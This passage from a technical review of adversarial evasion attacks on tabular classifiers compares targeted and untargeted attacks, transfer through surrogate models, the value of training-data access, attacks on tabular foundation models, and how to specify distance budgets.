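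Constrained BoundaryAttack breaks the order. On the 737 rows that the model did not label benign, the untargeted run changed 80 labels, while the targeted run moved 90 rows to class 0 and another 19 to other wrong classes. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 260 rows that the model first put in class 1. The untargeted run moved 1 of them to class 0, and the targeted run moved 33. From the other two attack classes together, the untargeted run moved 58 rows to class 0 and the targeted run moved 57.

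Silva and colleagues suggest that class 0 may be easier to reach than the neighbouring classes. That could explain a high targeted rate, but not why the untargeted search did worse, since it could also have ended in class 0. Rounding after the search may explain part of the gap, because it can undo a successful change. But the unconstrained BoundaryAttack shows the same reversal, so rounding can't explain all of it. That attack succeeded on 737 rows when targeted and 688 when untargeted, so the untargeted version missed at least 49 rows that could be changed. The untargeted result therefore understates how easily the model's predictions can change.

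Following the minimum formula, an evaluator can run a targeted search for each of the C − 1 wrong classes, in addition to the untargeted search, and count a row as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. This takes more computation, but every targeted success is also a valid untargeted success, so adding searches can only bring the measured rate closer to the true one. With constrained BoundaryAttack, combining just the two published runs raises the number of changed rows from 94 to at least 128. A2PM alone changed 892 rows, however, so searching every class does not make up for a weak method.

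The counts also show why an operator may want both results. Of the 94 labels that the untargeted BoundaryAttack changed, 59 went from an attack class to benign, 21 from one attack class to another, and 14 from benign to an attack class. Only the changes to benign let an intruder through. The last 14 are false alarms, which an attacker could use to overwhelm the people who check them.

### Models with two classes

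When a classifier has only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal for any row that the model classifies correctly. The targeted and untargeted FGSM formulas also give the same changed row under cross-entropy. The two label probabilities add up to 1, so any change that lowers the loss on one label raises the loss on the other.

This affects how to read the division of attacks by goal in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review. The review counts 61 attacks from 53 papers, since some papers propose several, but its tables list only 60 because they omit one of the targeted-only attacks.

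Dyrmishi and colleagues also state that "40 out of 53" deal only with binary classification. They present this as a share of classification work, but 53 is the total number of papers, and at least two of those attack only regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, so the exact base is unclear. Testing whether one wrong label is harder to reach than another requires at least three classes, so not all of the 23 attacks that support a chosen target can be counted as tests of this. Of the 22 such attacks in the tables, 15 come from cybersecurity, where the choice is often only between "benign" and "malicious", and the attacker's chosen label is "benign".

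In a two-class problem, a targeted threat model still has to specify which class the attacker starts from, because a model can resist attacks on declined applicants better than attacks on approved ones, or the reverse. Suppose a lender moves a flat boundary between "decline" and "approve" by 0.05 to make approval harder. Applicants who were already declined are now 0.05 further from approval, but those still approved are 0.05 closer to being declined. A study that attacked only declined applicants would report that the model had become more robust.

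Results that cover only one class should therefore be labeled with that class. Djilani and colleagues describe the adversary's aim as flipping rows to positive, but they measure robust accuracy only on the positive class. Only changes from positive to negative can lower that number, so their results measure attacks in the opposite direction. On LCLD, the credit-scoring table, they report a robust accuracy of 8.5% for TabPFNv2 under their strongest attack. This is strong evidence that the model misclassifies positive rows under attack, but it doesn't show how the model handles negative rows.

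### Transfer to another model

An attacker who has the training data but not the model can compute an attack on a surrogate model and then try it on the real one. A targeted attack carries over only if the real model makes the same mistake as the surrogate, whereas any mistake is enough for an untargeted attack.

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), a paper on images, defines two rates. The untargeted transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the first model that also fool the second. The targeted transfer rate is the share of examples reaching the chosen label on the first model that also reach it on the second.

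*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that images altered to make one model give a chosen label rarely made a different model give that label, and that larger changes to the image did not help. Later attacks transferred more often. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports a targeted transfer rate of 47% between two well-known image networks, nearly nine times the rate of the best earlier attack that optimised each image separately. The early failures were therefore partly due to the attacks used, and they are weak evidence about tabular data in any case.

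Sah and Ghasemzadeh provide a direct comparison on tabular data. They summarised recordings from wearable sensors as rows of 45 statistical features, with each row labelled by the wearer's activity. They then trained a neural network and five other models (a decision tree, a random forest, nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a support vector machine) on the same data. They computed attacks on the network and tried them on the other five. The columns ran from −1 to 1 and ε was 0.5, so each value could move by a quarter of its range. The target was always "sitting". The results for BIM were:

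| Dataset | On the network itself, untargeted / targeted | On the other five models, untargeted | On the other five models, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 99.8% / 99.3% | 84–90% | 25–42% |
| MHEALTH | 97.0% / 98.5% | 80–86% | 5–72% |
| Daily Log | 89.4% / 92.3% | 52–80% | 0.1–6% |

The two goals were about equally achievable on the network itself. The gap appeared only when the attacks were used on another model, so it reflects how poorly the chosen label transferred more than difficulty in reaching that label on the original network.

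Some gap between targeted and untargeted success rates is inevitable, because an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. UCI and Daily Log each have six activities, so each row has five wrong labels. If the transferred errors on UCI were spread evenly over those five, about 17% or 18% of rows would be classified as "sitting". The observed 25–42% is higher, which suggests that the attack's push towards "sitting" partly transferred. On Daily Log the same calculation gives 10–16%, and the observed rates are lower. Errors are seldom spread evenly, so this is only a rough benchmark. Targeted success also depends on the choice of attack. On UCI, adding momentum to the iterative attack raised targeted success against logistic regression from 40% to 69%.

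*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports much better targeted transfer on network-intrusion data, averaging 73% between models of the same type. This rate counts only examples that succeeded on the first model, and the models were more alike than a neural network and a decision tree. The result is compatible with Sah and Ghasemzadeh's, and together they suggest that targeted attacks can transfer well on tabular data if the surrogate resembles the real model. Neither study is recent, and Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested only one target label in this comparison, so the size of the gap on current tabular models is uncertain.

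The surrogate's training data may also matter. In further tests on raw sensor recordings, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained two networks of the same design on different groups of people. Untargeted attacks still transferred between them, but targeted attacks failed on all three datasets. They then trained the networks on sensors worn at different places on the body. Targeted success reached 80% from wrist to chest but stayed near zero from ankle to wrist, even though untargeted success from ankle to wrist reached 98%. A model that resists transferred attacks towards a chosen label may therefore still misclassify almost every changed input.

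## What the attacker gains from knowing the training data

An attacker who cannot read the real model has to train a surrogate on something, and the available data limit how closely the surrogate can follow the original. There are four main grades of access:

| Grade | What the attacker can read | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | every row and label the developer trained on | the developer used a public dataset |
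| Subset | some of those rows and labels | part of the table leaked |
| Same distribution | other labelled rows from the same population | the lender published a later sample of its loans |
| None | no labelled rows | an applicant has only their own record |

The full training set is at least as useful to an attacker as any subset, because the attacker can ignore the extra rows. Neither of the two middle grades of knowledge, a subset of the training rows and new rows from the same source, is always more useful than the other. For example, a hundred thousand new rows from a lender may train a better surrogate model than a hundred of the rows the lender used for training.

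Access to the training data is separate from access to the model and from knowledge of the feasibility constraints. An attacker who copies a model file from a server has the weights but no training rows, while one who downloads a public credit dataset may have every training row but no way to query the lender's model. With four levels of data access, three of model access (white-box, query-only or none) and two of constraint knowledge, there are 24 combinations.

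### Earlier schemes

Biggio and colleagues' 2013 threat model lists the training set and the trained model as separate items of knowledge. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov used a similar list: the features (F), the training set (T), and the algorithm with its parameters (C). They rated the attacker's knowledge of each as high or low, which gives eight scenarios. In scenario FT, the attacker knows a lot about the features and the training data but little about the algorithm. They studied only the four scenarios with high knowledge of the features, because they knew of no technique for an attacker without it.

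The test case was PDFRATE, an online service that estimates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. It uses a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that vote. The developers trained one of its models on 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files from a public collection and published a list identifying them, so an outsider could rebuild the training set.

The attacker could freely change about a sixth of the features and only increase another sixth. On 100 malicious files, these changes lowered the median score from almost 100% to about 33%. An attacker who also had the training set and knew the type of classifier lowered it to about 28%, a further drop of about 5 points. If the service flagged files that scored above 50%, the median file would have evaded detection in both cases.

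Šrndić and Laskov count knowledge as high if it gives the attacker a substantial advantage. This makes "high knowledge of the training data" useful by definition, which limits the scheme as a measure of what knowledge is worth. F also mixes knowledge with capability, because it covers which features the attacker can modify.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes attackers along four dimensions: how much they know about the features, the learning algorithm and the training instances, and how much control they have. The paper's main attack is a poisoning attack, but it also reports that an earlier evasion attack becomes less effective when it has to transfer with limited knowledge or control. Neither scheme treats feasibility constraints as a separate kind of knowledge, although on some tables knowing them matters more than anything else the attacker knows.

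### What the rows supply

At the simplest level, the training rows show an attacker the range and scale of each column. With the full set, the attacker can compute the same minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation as the developer, and so measure distances in the same units. A sample gives only estimates. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 200,000 euros in the full table but only to 150,000 in the attacker's subset. A raise of 15,000 euros is then 0.1 in the attacker's min-max units but 0.075 in the developer's, so the attacker makes smaller changes than the threat model allows. A separate sample from the same distribution may have a wider range than the training data, in which case the attacker may exceed the budget without knowing it.

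The rows also contain evidence about how columns relate to each other. For example, an attacker who suspects that the number of open accounts never exceeds the total number of accounts can check every row and reject the rule if any row violates it. Finding no violations doesn't prove the rule, however many rows there are.

The attacker can imitate training rows from other classes. In what Šrndić and Laskov call a mimicry attack, the attacker makes a malicious file resemble a known benign one. If the model gives a row b a label other than y, and the attacker may make all the changes needed to turn x into b, then the minimum adversarial distance ρ(x) is at most d(x, b). Models usually classify most of their training rows correctly, so the distance from x to the nearest training row of another class is a reasonable guess at an upper limit on ρ(x), and the attacker can compute it without the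 model.

The attacker can also train a surrogate model on the data and use it for a transfer attack. Šrndić and Laskov point out that the attacker can then prepare the whole attack offline and submit only the final result, whereas repeated queries to the real system might attract attention.

A surrogate can be inaccurate and still be useful. For a flat boundary and the straight-line distance, suppose the attacker moves at an angle θ to the best direction. Each unit of distance then brings the row only cos θ units closer to the boundary, so the attacker has to go further than:

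**ρ(x) / cos θ**

In the lending example, the best direction is (3, 4) and ρ(x) is 0.1. Suppose the surrogate swaps the relative importance of income and savings, giving (4, 3). The cosine between the two directions is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the attacker must move about 0.104 instead of 0.1. With a budget of 0.2, any direction less than 60° from the best one would succeed if the attacker used the whole budget instead of stopping at the surrogate's boundary. This calculation assumes a flat boundary, which real models rarely have, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests why a surrogate trained on different rows from the same population may work almost as well as one trained on the exact rows.

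### What the rows leave out

The training set doesn't reveal the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers or trees) or the random choices made during training. Even an attacker with PDFRATE's training files and exact settings would grow different trees without the random seed, because each tree learns from a random sample of the files.

Knowing the training data may not tell the attacker which features the model uses. Developers often compute new columns from the raw records and discard others, so "the training data" can mean either the raw records or the final table. The credit-scoring table LCLD, for example, comes from public Lending Club data with 151 columns. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) removed columns with too many missing values and any that a lender would not have at the time of the application. After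 further processing and one-hot encoding, the table had 47 input columns. An attacker who had the public file but did not know these steps would have to guess which columns the model receives.

PDFRATE's training files were public, but its developers had described only 135 of its 202 features, so the files alone were not enough to reproduce the full processed table. A threat model that grants access to the training data should therefore specify whether the attacker has the raw records, the processed table or both.

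### The ten-scenario study

The 2023 study by Simonetto and colleagues was an early systematic test of how much each kind of knowledge matters. It has five basic scenarios:

| Scenario | Model access | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| A | white-box | full set |
| B | queries only | full set |
| C | none | full set |
| D | none | 10% of the set |
| E | none | other rows from the same distribution |

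Each scenario has two versions, one in which the attacker knows the feasibility constraints and one in which the attacker doesn't, which makes ten.

The attacks targeted three neural networks: RLN, which learns how strongly to penalise each of its weights; TabTransformer, which processes categorical columns with the attention mechanism used in language models; and VIME, which first learns an encoding of the rows. The tables were LCLD, URL (phishing addresses) and CTU (botnet traffic). Each attack could move a row by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, and all attacked rows came from the class an attacker would want to escape. In scenarios C, D and E, the surrogate had a different architecture from the target. Each result is an average over two surrogates and five random seeds.

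These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, when the attacker knows the constraints and the target has had ordinary training:

| Table and model | No attack | White-box (A) | Full set (C) | 10% of it (D) | Same distribution (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, RLN | 94.4 | 12.3 | 39.7 | 53.3 | 51.8 |
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 8.8 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 40.5 |
| URL, VIME | 92.5 | 49.2 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 86.1 |
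| LCLD, RLN | 68.1 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 30.9 | 23.1 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 70.6 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 20.0 |
| LCLD, VIME | 66.6 | 6.6 | 28.2 | 36.6 | 28.9 |
| CTU, RLN | 97.8 | 94.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| CTU, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1 | 40.8 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

On LCLD, attackers with no access to the model still flipped most of its correct predictions, and having the exact training rows made little difference. When the attacker had other rows from the same distribution instead, robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points for RLN and 0.7 for VIME, and fell by 3.1 for TabTransformer. On URL, it rose for all three, by 12.1, 4.8 and 2.1 points respectively. White-box access helped attackers more, lowering robust accuracy on these two tables by a further 9.6 to 34.8 points compared with having the full training set alone.

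Even the 12.1-point difference for RLN on URL is uncertain. With the full training set, individual runs against that model ranged from 16.9% to 63.0%. The white-box runs stayed between 11.8% and 13.5%, so the random seed had little effect there, and most of the spread with the full training set probably comes from the choice of surrogate. For this model, picking the better of two surrogate architectures may have mattered more than having the exact training rows.

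The 10% subset was less useful to the attacker than the same-distribution sample in all six URL and LCLD cases. URL has only 11,430 rows, and the group kept a quarter of them for testing, so the 10% subset had fewer than 860. The same-distribution samples were probably larger. If so, these results suggest that the amount of data the attacker has matters more than whether the developer trained on it.

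Simonetto and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need access to the training data, but they also argue that access to the training distribution is critical. These claims are compatible because a fresh sample can represent the distribution without containing any training row. Scenario E directly supports the first claim on URL and LCLD, but no scenario tests the second, since even the weakest attacker has labelled rows from the right distribution. Testing it would require an attacker without such rows.

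They suggest that scenario E could represent an attacker who uses one bank's public data against another bank. This seems optimistic for the attacker, because the two banks may have different customers and lending rules. But attacks can succeed despite some mismatch. In Sah and Ghasemzadeh's sensor experiments, untargeted attacks transferred between networks trained on different groups of people.

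Adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked rows with their correct labels during training, made the level of data access even less important. For each of the six adversarially trained models on URL and LCLD, results with the full training set and with same-distribution data differed by less than 2 points. Transferred attacks still lowered accuracy by about 5 to 8 points on URL. On LCLD they had almost no effect on RLN and TabTransformer, but VIME's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 38.1% when the attacker had the full training set. These figures may overstate the protection, because the surrogates had ordinary training and an attacker who expected this defence could train a surrogate adversarially.

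### Data without the constraints

On LCLD, attacks were much more effective when the attacker knew the constraints. Against an attacker who had the full training set but did not know the constraints, the three networks kept robust accuracies of 66.1% to 68.6%, at most 2 points below their accuracy without an attack. White-box access without knowledge of the constraints reduced RLN's robust accuracy only to 54.2% and left the other two networks above 65%. An attacker who had the training data and the constraints but not the model reduced RLN's robust accuracy to 18.5%.

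Simonetto and colleagues again count invalid records as failed attacks, so these results mostly reflect attackers producing invalid records, not models classifying the changed rows correctly.

The paper states that models are completely robust to transferred attacks when the attacker doesn't know the constraints, and that this holds on all three tables. Its results for URL contradict this. An attacker with the full training set but no knowledge of the constraints reduced RLN to 43.1% and TabTransformer to 41.6%, compared with 39.7% and 35.7% when the attacker knew the constraints. This is probably because the URL rules are inequalities and if-then conditions, which many changes satisfy by chance, while more than half of the LCLD rules are equations.

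The attacker in these versions is also probably less informed than a real one would be. Their paper defines the permitted range of each LCLD column as the lowest and highest values in the training set, which anyone with that set can compute. An attacker with 915,000 training rows could also look for sums that always hold between columns. The attacker can therefore learn some constraints from the data, so the gap between the two versions overstates what a separate source of domain knowledge would add.

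### Why nothing transferred on CTU

On CTU, transferred attacks did not change any model's accuracy, but for VIME this is weak evidence that it would withstand a better surrogate. VIME was the only one of the three models that the white-box attack damaged badly, and its surrogates were RLN and TabTransformer. The attack algorithm returns the original row whenever it fails on the surrogate. It failed on nearly every row for RLN and on every row for TabTransformer, so there was almost nothing to transfer.

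The attack often succeeded on VIME, one of the surrogates for RLN and TabTransformer, but none of those successes transferred to either model. This is better evidence of resistance, though it covers only one useful surrogate and one search setting. A longer search with query access reduced RLN to 1.0% on this table, so harmful rows within the budget exist for that model, and the attacker failed to find them using these surrogates.

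### Models that contain their training data

For some classifiers, knowing the training data is almost the same as knowing the model. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training rows and gives a new row the label of the closest one, or the majority label among the k closest. It has no trained weights, so an attacker who has the rows and knows the scaling, the distance metric and k has the entire model.

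Suppose the lender uses the single nearest row. The applicant at (0.4, 0.5) is 0.05 from a declined applicant at (0.35, 0.5) and 0.25 from an approved one at (0.65, 0.5), and no other stored row is close enough to matter. The boundary is halfway between the two stored rows, at an income of 0.5, so the attacker needs to raise the applicant's income by just over 0.1. An attacker with a slightly different sample, in which the approved applicant is at 0.61, would put the boundary at 0.48. If they stopped just past that point, the real model would still decline the applicant.

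With the exact rows, anyone can also calculate a distance that is certainly too short. Let a be the nearest stored row with label y and b the nearest with any other label, and suppose that d(x, a) is smaller than d(x, b). Moving x by a distance r increases its distance from a by at most r and reduces its distance from every differently labelled row by at most r. A nearest-neighbour attack therefore can't succeed if r is less than:

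**[d(x, b) − d(x, a)] / 2**

For this applicant the limit is (0.25 − 0.05)/2 = 0.1. The argument works for every distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

Tabular foundation models combine stored rows with trained weights. Djilani and colleagues write the prediction as:

**h(x | X_context, Y_context, θ)**

X_context and Y_context are the labelled rows in the context, and θ is the pretrained weights. Anyone can download the weights of models such as TabPFNv2 and TabICL. An attacker who also has the exact context and knows how the developer preprocesses it can run an identical copy of the model and compute its gradients. With an ordinary neural network, an attacker who knew the training data and preprocessing would still lack the weights.

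Their results on defences show how much the context matters. They replaced rows in TabPFNv2's context with attacked versions of the same rows, keeping the correct labels and without changing the weights. This raised robust accuracy on LCLD from 9.0% to 41.2%, while adversarial training of the weights with the same attack raised it only to 12.0%. The attacker in their threat model can read the context, so this improvement does not depend on keeping the context secret.

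### White-box attacks on foundation models

In the main experiment of Djilani and colleagues, the attacker can read both the weights and the context, and the budget is again 0.5. On the positive class of LCLD, the attack reduces accuracy from 59.7% to the 8.5% mentioned earlier for TabPFNv2 (9.0% in their results table), from 59.6% to 10.2% for TabICL, and from 66.0% to 52.6% for STG.

STG is the best of the seven conventional models tested, so the comparison doesn't show that foundation models are unusually weak. On LCLD, four other neural networks ended between 0.0% and 5.6%, below both foundation models, while XGBoost ended at 10.3% and a random forest at 27.5%. On WIDS, a table of intensive-care patients, the foundation models ended at about 31% each, against 63.6% for STG and 5.5% for TabNet, another neural network.

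### How much of the context the attacker needs

A foundation model's context may contain only part of the developer's training set. Djilani and colleagues used at most 10,000 rows as context, while the LCLD dataset has 915,000 training rows. They tried ten random samples, with and without balancing the classes, and kept the one that worked best on validation data. An attacker with the whole training set would still not know which rows the developer chose.

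They tested this by attacking a copy of the foundation model with a different context and then trying the changed rows on the original. The copy had either a tenth of the original context or another 10,000 rows from the full training set. Robust accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

| Table and model | No attack | A tenth of the context | Another 10,000 rows | Exact context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
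| LCLD, TabPFNv2 | 59.6 | 46.0 | 32.6 | 9.2 |
| LCLD, TabICL | 59.6 | 43.4 | 27.9 | 10.1 |
| URL, TabPFNv2 | 97.0 | 62.2 | – | 25.4 |
| URL, TabICL | 96.7 | 53.5 | – | 20.3 |
| WIDS, TabPFNv2 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| WIDS, TabICL | 75.5 | 50.4 | 40.3 | 30.5 |

URL has no figures for another sample because its whole training set fits into the context.

The paper's text states that on LCLD, having more data from the same distribution is more effective than having the exact context, but the table shows the reverse. The intended comparison may have been with a tenth of the exact context, which would fit the figures.

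On LCLD, having the exact training rows instead of another sample of the same size gained the attacker 23.4 points against TabPFNv2 and 17.8 against TabICL. In the ten-scenario study, the exact rows gained the attacker at most 4.6 points on LCLD. We would expect this difference if the rows are part of a foundation model but not part of the models in the ten-scenario study. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the foundation-model attacker also has the right weights, while the surrogates in the ten-scenario study had the wrong architecture. The gain also depends on the table, since the exact rows gained the attacker only 4.6 points against TabPFNv2 on WIDS.

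### Transfer to and from foundation models

An attacker who doesn't know the context can use a conventional surrogate instead. Djilani and colleagues computed attacks on each of their nine models and tried them on all the others. For the two foundation models as targets, the most and least effective of the seven conventional surrogates produced these robust accuracies:

| Table and target | White-box attack | Most effective surrogate | Least effective surrogate |
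|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabPFNv2 | 9.2 | 9.9 (VIME) | 52.1 (STG) |
| LCLD, TabICL | 10.1 | 8.8 (VIME) | 52.2 (STG) |
| URL, TabPFNv2 | 25.4 | 62.5 (XGBoost) | 90.0 (VIME) |
| URL, TabICL | 20.3 | 17.5 (RLN) | 72.9 (TabNet) |
| WIDS, TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 50.4 (XGBoost) | 65.4 (STG) |
| WIDS, TabICL | 30.5 | 56.4 (TabTransformer) | 71.8 (TabNet) |

On LCLD, rows computed on VIME damaged TabPFNv2 as much as a white-box attack did, and far more than rows computed on TabPFNv2 itself with a different context, which left the model at 32.6%. Keeping the context secret would therefore have given the lender little protection. On WIDS, secrecy would have helped more, because every conventional surrogate was much less effective than the white-box attack.

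However, the attacker can't count on finding the right surrogate. VIME was the best surrogate for TabPFNv2 on LCLD and the worst on URL. An attacker who has the training data but can't query the target has no direct way to tell which case applies.

Foundation models can also serve as surrogates, and they are convenient because the attacker only has to supply labelled rows, with no training. However, they were seldom the most effective surrogates. On LCLD, attacks computed on TabPFNv2 left XGBoost at 32.7%, while those computed on VIME left it at 10.2%. The main exception was WIDS, where attacks computed on TabICL and TabPFNv2 reduced XGBoost from 80.4% to about 57%, further than those from any conventional surrogate. Conventional neural networks were often harder to fool with attacks computed on foundation models. On LCLD, for example, STG fell only from 66.0% to 65.0% under attacks from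 either one.

Some transferred attacks did better than a direct attack on the target, including two on TabICL in the table above. The largest gap was for the random forest on LCLD, which kept 27.5% under direct attack but only 6.5% on rows computed on VIME. A direct attack on a forest has to search without gradients, because the forest's output changes in steps, and the search evidently missed many rows that an attack on a neural surrogate found. Full access to a model therefore doesn't guarantee the strongest attack on it, and an evaluator who has the training data should try surrogates as well.

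## Specifying the distance budget

Most of the attacks in the previous section had a budget of 0.5, but that number alone doesn't tell a reader how far an attacker could change a row. A budget ε has a definite meaning only if the evaluator also states:

- the norm, which is the rule for adding up changes across columns;
- the space in which the norm applies, and the scaling of its columns;
- the data that determined the scaling;
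- the encoding of categories;
- the size itself.

Changing any of the first four can turn a successful attack into a failed one, even if the model and ε stay the same.

### Norms

Four measures of perturbation size are in common use. He, Ouyang and colleagues use L1, L2 and L∞ to measure how far a changed row is from the original, and L0 to count the columns that differ (*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, 2024). The table applies all four to the applicant in the worked example, who is at (0.4, 0.5) and needs the "refer" score to rise by 0.5.

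| Measure | Definition | Distance to "refer" | Extra income and savings, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of columns that change | 1 | 0 and 6,250 (one of many options) |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.125 | 0 and 6,250 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.1 | 12,000 and 4,000 |
| L∞ | largest absolute change in any column | 0.071 | 14,286 and 3,571 |

The "refer" score rises by 3 per unit of income and 4 per unit of savings. L1 adds the changes in the two columns, so the attacker does best to change only savings, and the distance is 0.5/4 = 0.125. L∞ counts only the larger change, so the attacker does best to move both columns by the same amount, and the distance is 0.5/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.071. With a budget of 0.08, the attack succeeds under L∞ but fails under L1 and L2.

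An L0 budget limits how many columns the attacker can change, but not the size of each change. With a budget of 1, the attacker could raise savings from zero to the highest value in the table, so an L0 budget usually needs a second limit.

The gap between the norms grows with the number of columns. For a change δ to n columns:

**L∞(δ) ≤ L2(δ) ≤ √n · L∞(δ)**

If an attacker moves each of 100 columns by 0.1, the L∞ distance is 0.1, the L2 distance is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, and the L1 distance is 10. Because the L∞ distance never exceeds the L2 distance, a proof that no change within an L∞ distance of 0.1 alters the label also covers every change within an L2 distance of 0.1. With 100 columns, a proof for an L2 distance of 0.1 covers all L∞ changes only up to 0.01.

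An evaluator can also combine norms. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026), which studies images, gives the attacker a shared L1 budget and also caps the change at each point of the image. If the lender's evaluator capped each column at 0.1, the L1 distance to "refer" would rise from 0.125 to 0.133, because the attacker could no longer make the whole change in savings.

### Scaling and the data behind it

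The worked example uses min-max scaling, with ranges of 200,000 euros for income and 50,000 for savings. Suppose the standard deviations are 40,000 and 5,000 euros, and the evaluator measures distance in those units instead. The model, the applicant and the norm (L2) stay the same, but the nearest successful change is different:

| | Ranges | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra income | 12,000 euros | 23,077 euros |
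| Extra savings | 4,000 euros | 1,923 euros |
| Distance | 0.1 | 0.69 |

Savings in this table are mostly close together, so a change of 4,000 euros is only 0.08 of the range but 0.8 of a standard deviation. Measuring in standard deviations makes changes to savings use more of the budget, so the smallest change that evades the classifier relies more on income. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 would succeed easily under the distance measure in the first column of the table and fail under the one in the second.

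Minimum and maximum values depend on single rows. Suppose a table has 10,000 applicants with a mean income of 50,000 euros, and one applicant with an income of a million is added. Under min-max scaling, a step of 0.1 in income grows from 20,000 to 100,000 euros, while the standard deviation grows only from 40,000 to about 41,100. At the same ε, an evaluator who removes outliers before min-max scaling therefore tests a much weaker attacker than one who keeps them.

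The budget also depends on whether the scale comes from the training rows or the test rows. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) takes the minimum and maximum from the training set, which gives every test row the same budget in original units. If a tester rescaled each new sample by its own minimum and maximum, the budget would vary between samples.

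When the model receives a transformed column, such as the logarithm of income, a claim should specify whether ε applies before or after the transformation. A step of 0.1 in the natural logarithm multiplies income by about 1.105, which adds about 2,100 euros to an income of 20,000 and about 21,000 euros to an income of 200,000. A budget set in euros would allow the same change at both incomes. Whether the logarithmic budget is sensible depends on the fraud in question.

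### What a change of category costs

Swapping one category for another in one-hot encoding moves the input a distance of √2 (about 1.41) under L2, more than the largest possible change in a min-max scaled column. The distance is 2 under L0 or L1 but only 1 under L∞, the same as moving a scaled numeric column across its whole range.

Making k swaps in different columns gives a distance of 2k under L0 or L1 and √(2k) under L2, but only 1 under L∞, whatever the value of k. An L∞ budget below 1 therefore allows no swaps, and a budget of 1 allows any number of them. With min-max scaling, a budget of 1 also lets the attacker turn any row into any other row in the table.

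A budget too small to swap one category for another still allows fractional values in a one-hot encoding. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, an attack can change [0, 1, 0] to [0.3, 0.7, 0], but rounding this to the nearest valid record restores the original category. If the model's label changed only because of such fractions, the attack would not work through an application form.

Simonetto and colleagues report results with an L2 budget of 0.5. If the categories are ordinary one-hot columns of zeros and ones, swapping one category for another moves the row by 1.41, which exceeds the budget, so the robust accuracies would describe changes to the other columns only. A swap would fit only if the evaluator had multiplied the one-hot columns by about 0.35 or less. Anyone who cites these results for a table where the categories matter should check the scaling first.

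Standardising the one-hot columns makes the distance for a category swap even larger, by an amount that depends on the categories. If a share p of the rows has a 1 in a one-hot column, the column's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than 0.5. Changing a 0 to a 1 therefore moves the value by at least 2 standard deviations, and by about 10 for a category that only 1% of rows have. The largest budget in Nassiri and colleagues' foundation-model experiments, 0.5 standard deviations per column, would rule out every swap if they standardised one-hot columns too.

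An evaluator who wants to include category swaps in the threat model can rescale the one-hot columns to set the distance of a swap. For example, multiplying them by 1/√2 gives one swap an L2 distance of 1, the same as a full-range numeric change. The choice of scale is somewhat arbitrary, but no more so than leaving the columns unscaled.

### AURORA's mixed distance

Another option is to measure numeric and categorical columns separately and add the results. In their AURORA tool, Silva and colleagues take the Euclidean (L2) distance over scaled numeric columns and add the Hamming distance over one-hot columns, which counts the positions that differ. Each swap therefore adds 2. A changed row counts as plausible if its total distance is no more than:

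**2C + the sum over numeric columns of |median|**

Here C is the number of categorical columns. This threshold adapts to the table, so nobody has to choose ε by hand, but it doesn't work well as a budget.

The first term, 2C, is enough for the attacker to change every category at once. The network-intrusion case study had two categorical columns, the protocol and the connection state, and two numeric ones. For the attacks that changed any labels, the thresholds were between 4.02 and 4.07, with 4 coming from the categories and almost nothing from the medians. Constrained HopSkipJumpAttack had a reported distance of 4.0, which is the distance for a row whose categories both change and whose numeric values barely change. The attack's results kept their full weight.

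The attacker can also use the category allowance for numeric changes. If the numeric columns are min-max scaled, two of them can move at most √2 in total. A row with one category swap then stays below 3.42 however much its numeric values change, so the threshold would restrict numeric changes only in rows where both categories change.

The second term depends on where a column's zero lies, although the distance between two rows does not. Suppose ages run from 20 to 70 with a median of 40. After min-max scaling, the median is 0.4, which adds an allowance of 20 years. If the table records year of birth instead, the same median applicant is at 0.6, which adds 30 years. Standardisation causes a different problem, because a column with a symmetric distribution then has a median of 0 and adds no allowance.

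The units also matter if the table has any categorical columns. Without scaling, an allowance of 4 from the category term would correspond to a change of 4 euros in income if the table records income in euros, and 4,000 euros if it records income in thousands. Silva and colleagues scale the numeric columns, but a reader would still need to know how.

The medians were computed from the rows that an attack changed successfully, so each attack got its own threshold. ZOO, which changed no labels, got a threshold of 0. A threat model should specify the budget before anyone runs an attack.

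Results beyond the threshold still count, but with less weight. The weight falls linearly from 1 at the threshold to 0.1 at twice the threshold, and more slowly after that. With a threshold of 4, a distance of 6 gets a weight of 0.55. The unconstrained targeted attacks had a distance of 145.6 and a weight of about 0.0014, which reduced their success rate from 100% to 0.14%. The weighted rate isn't a share of rows, so readers can't compare it directly with an ordinary success rate.

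### Weighted distances

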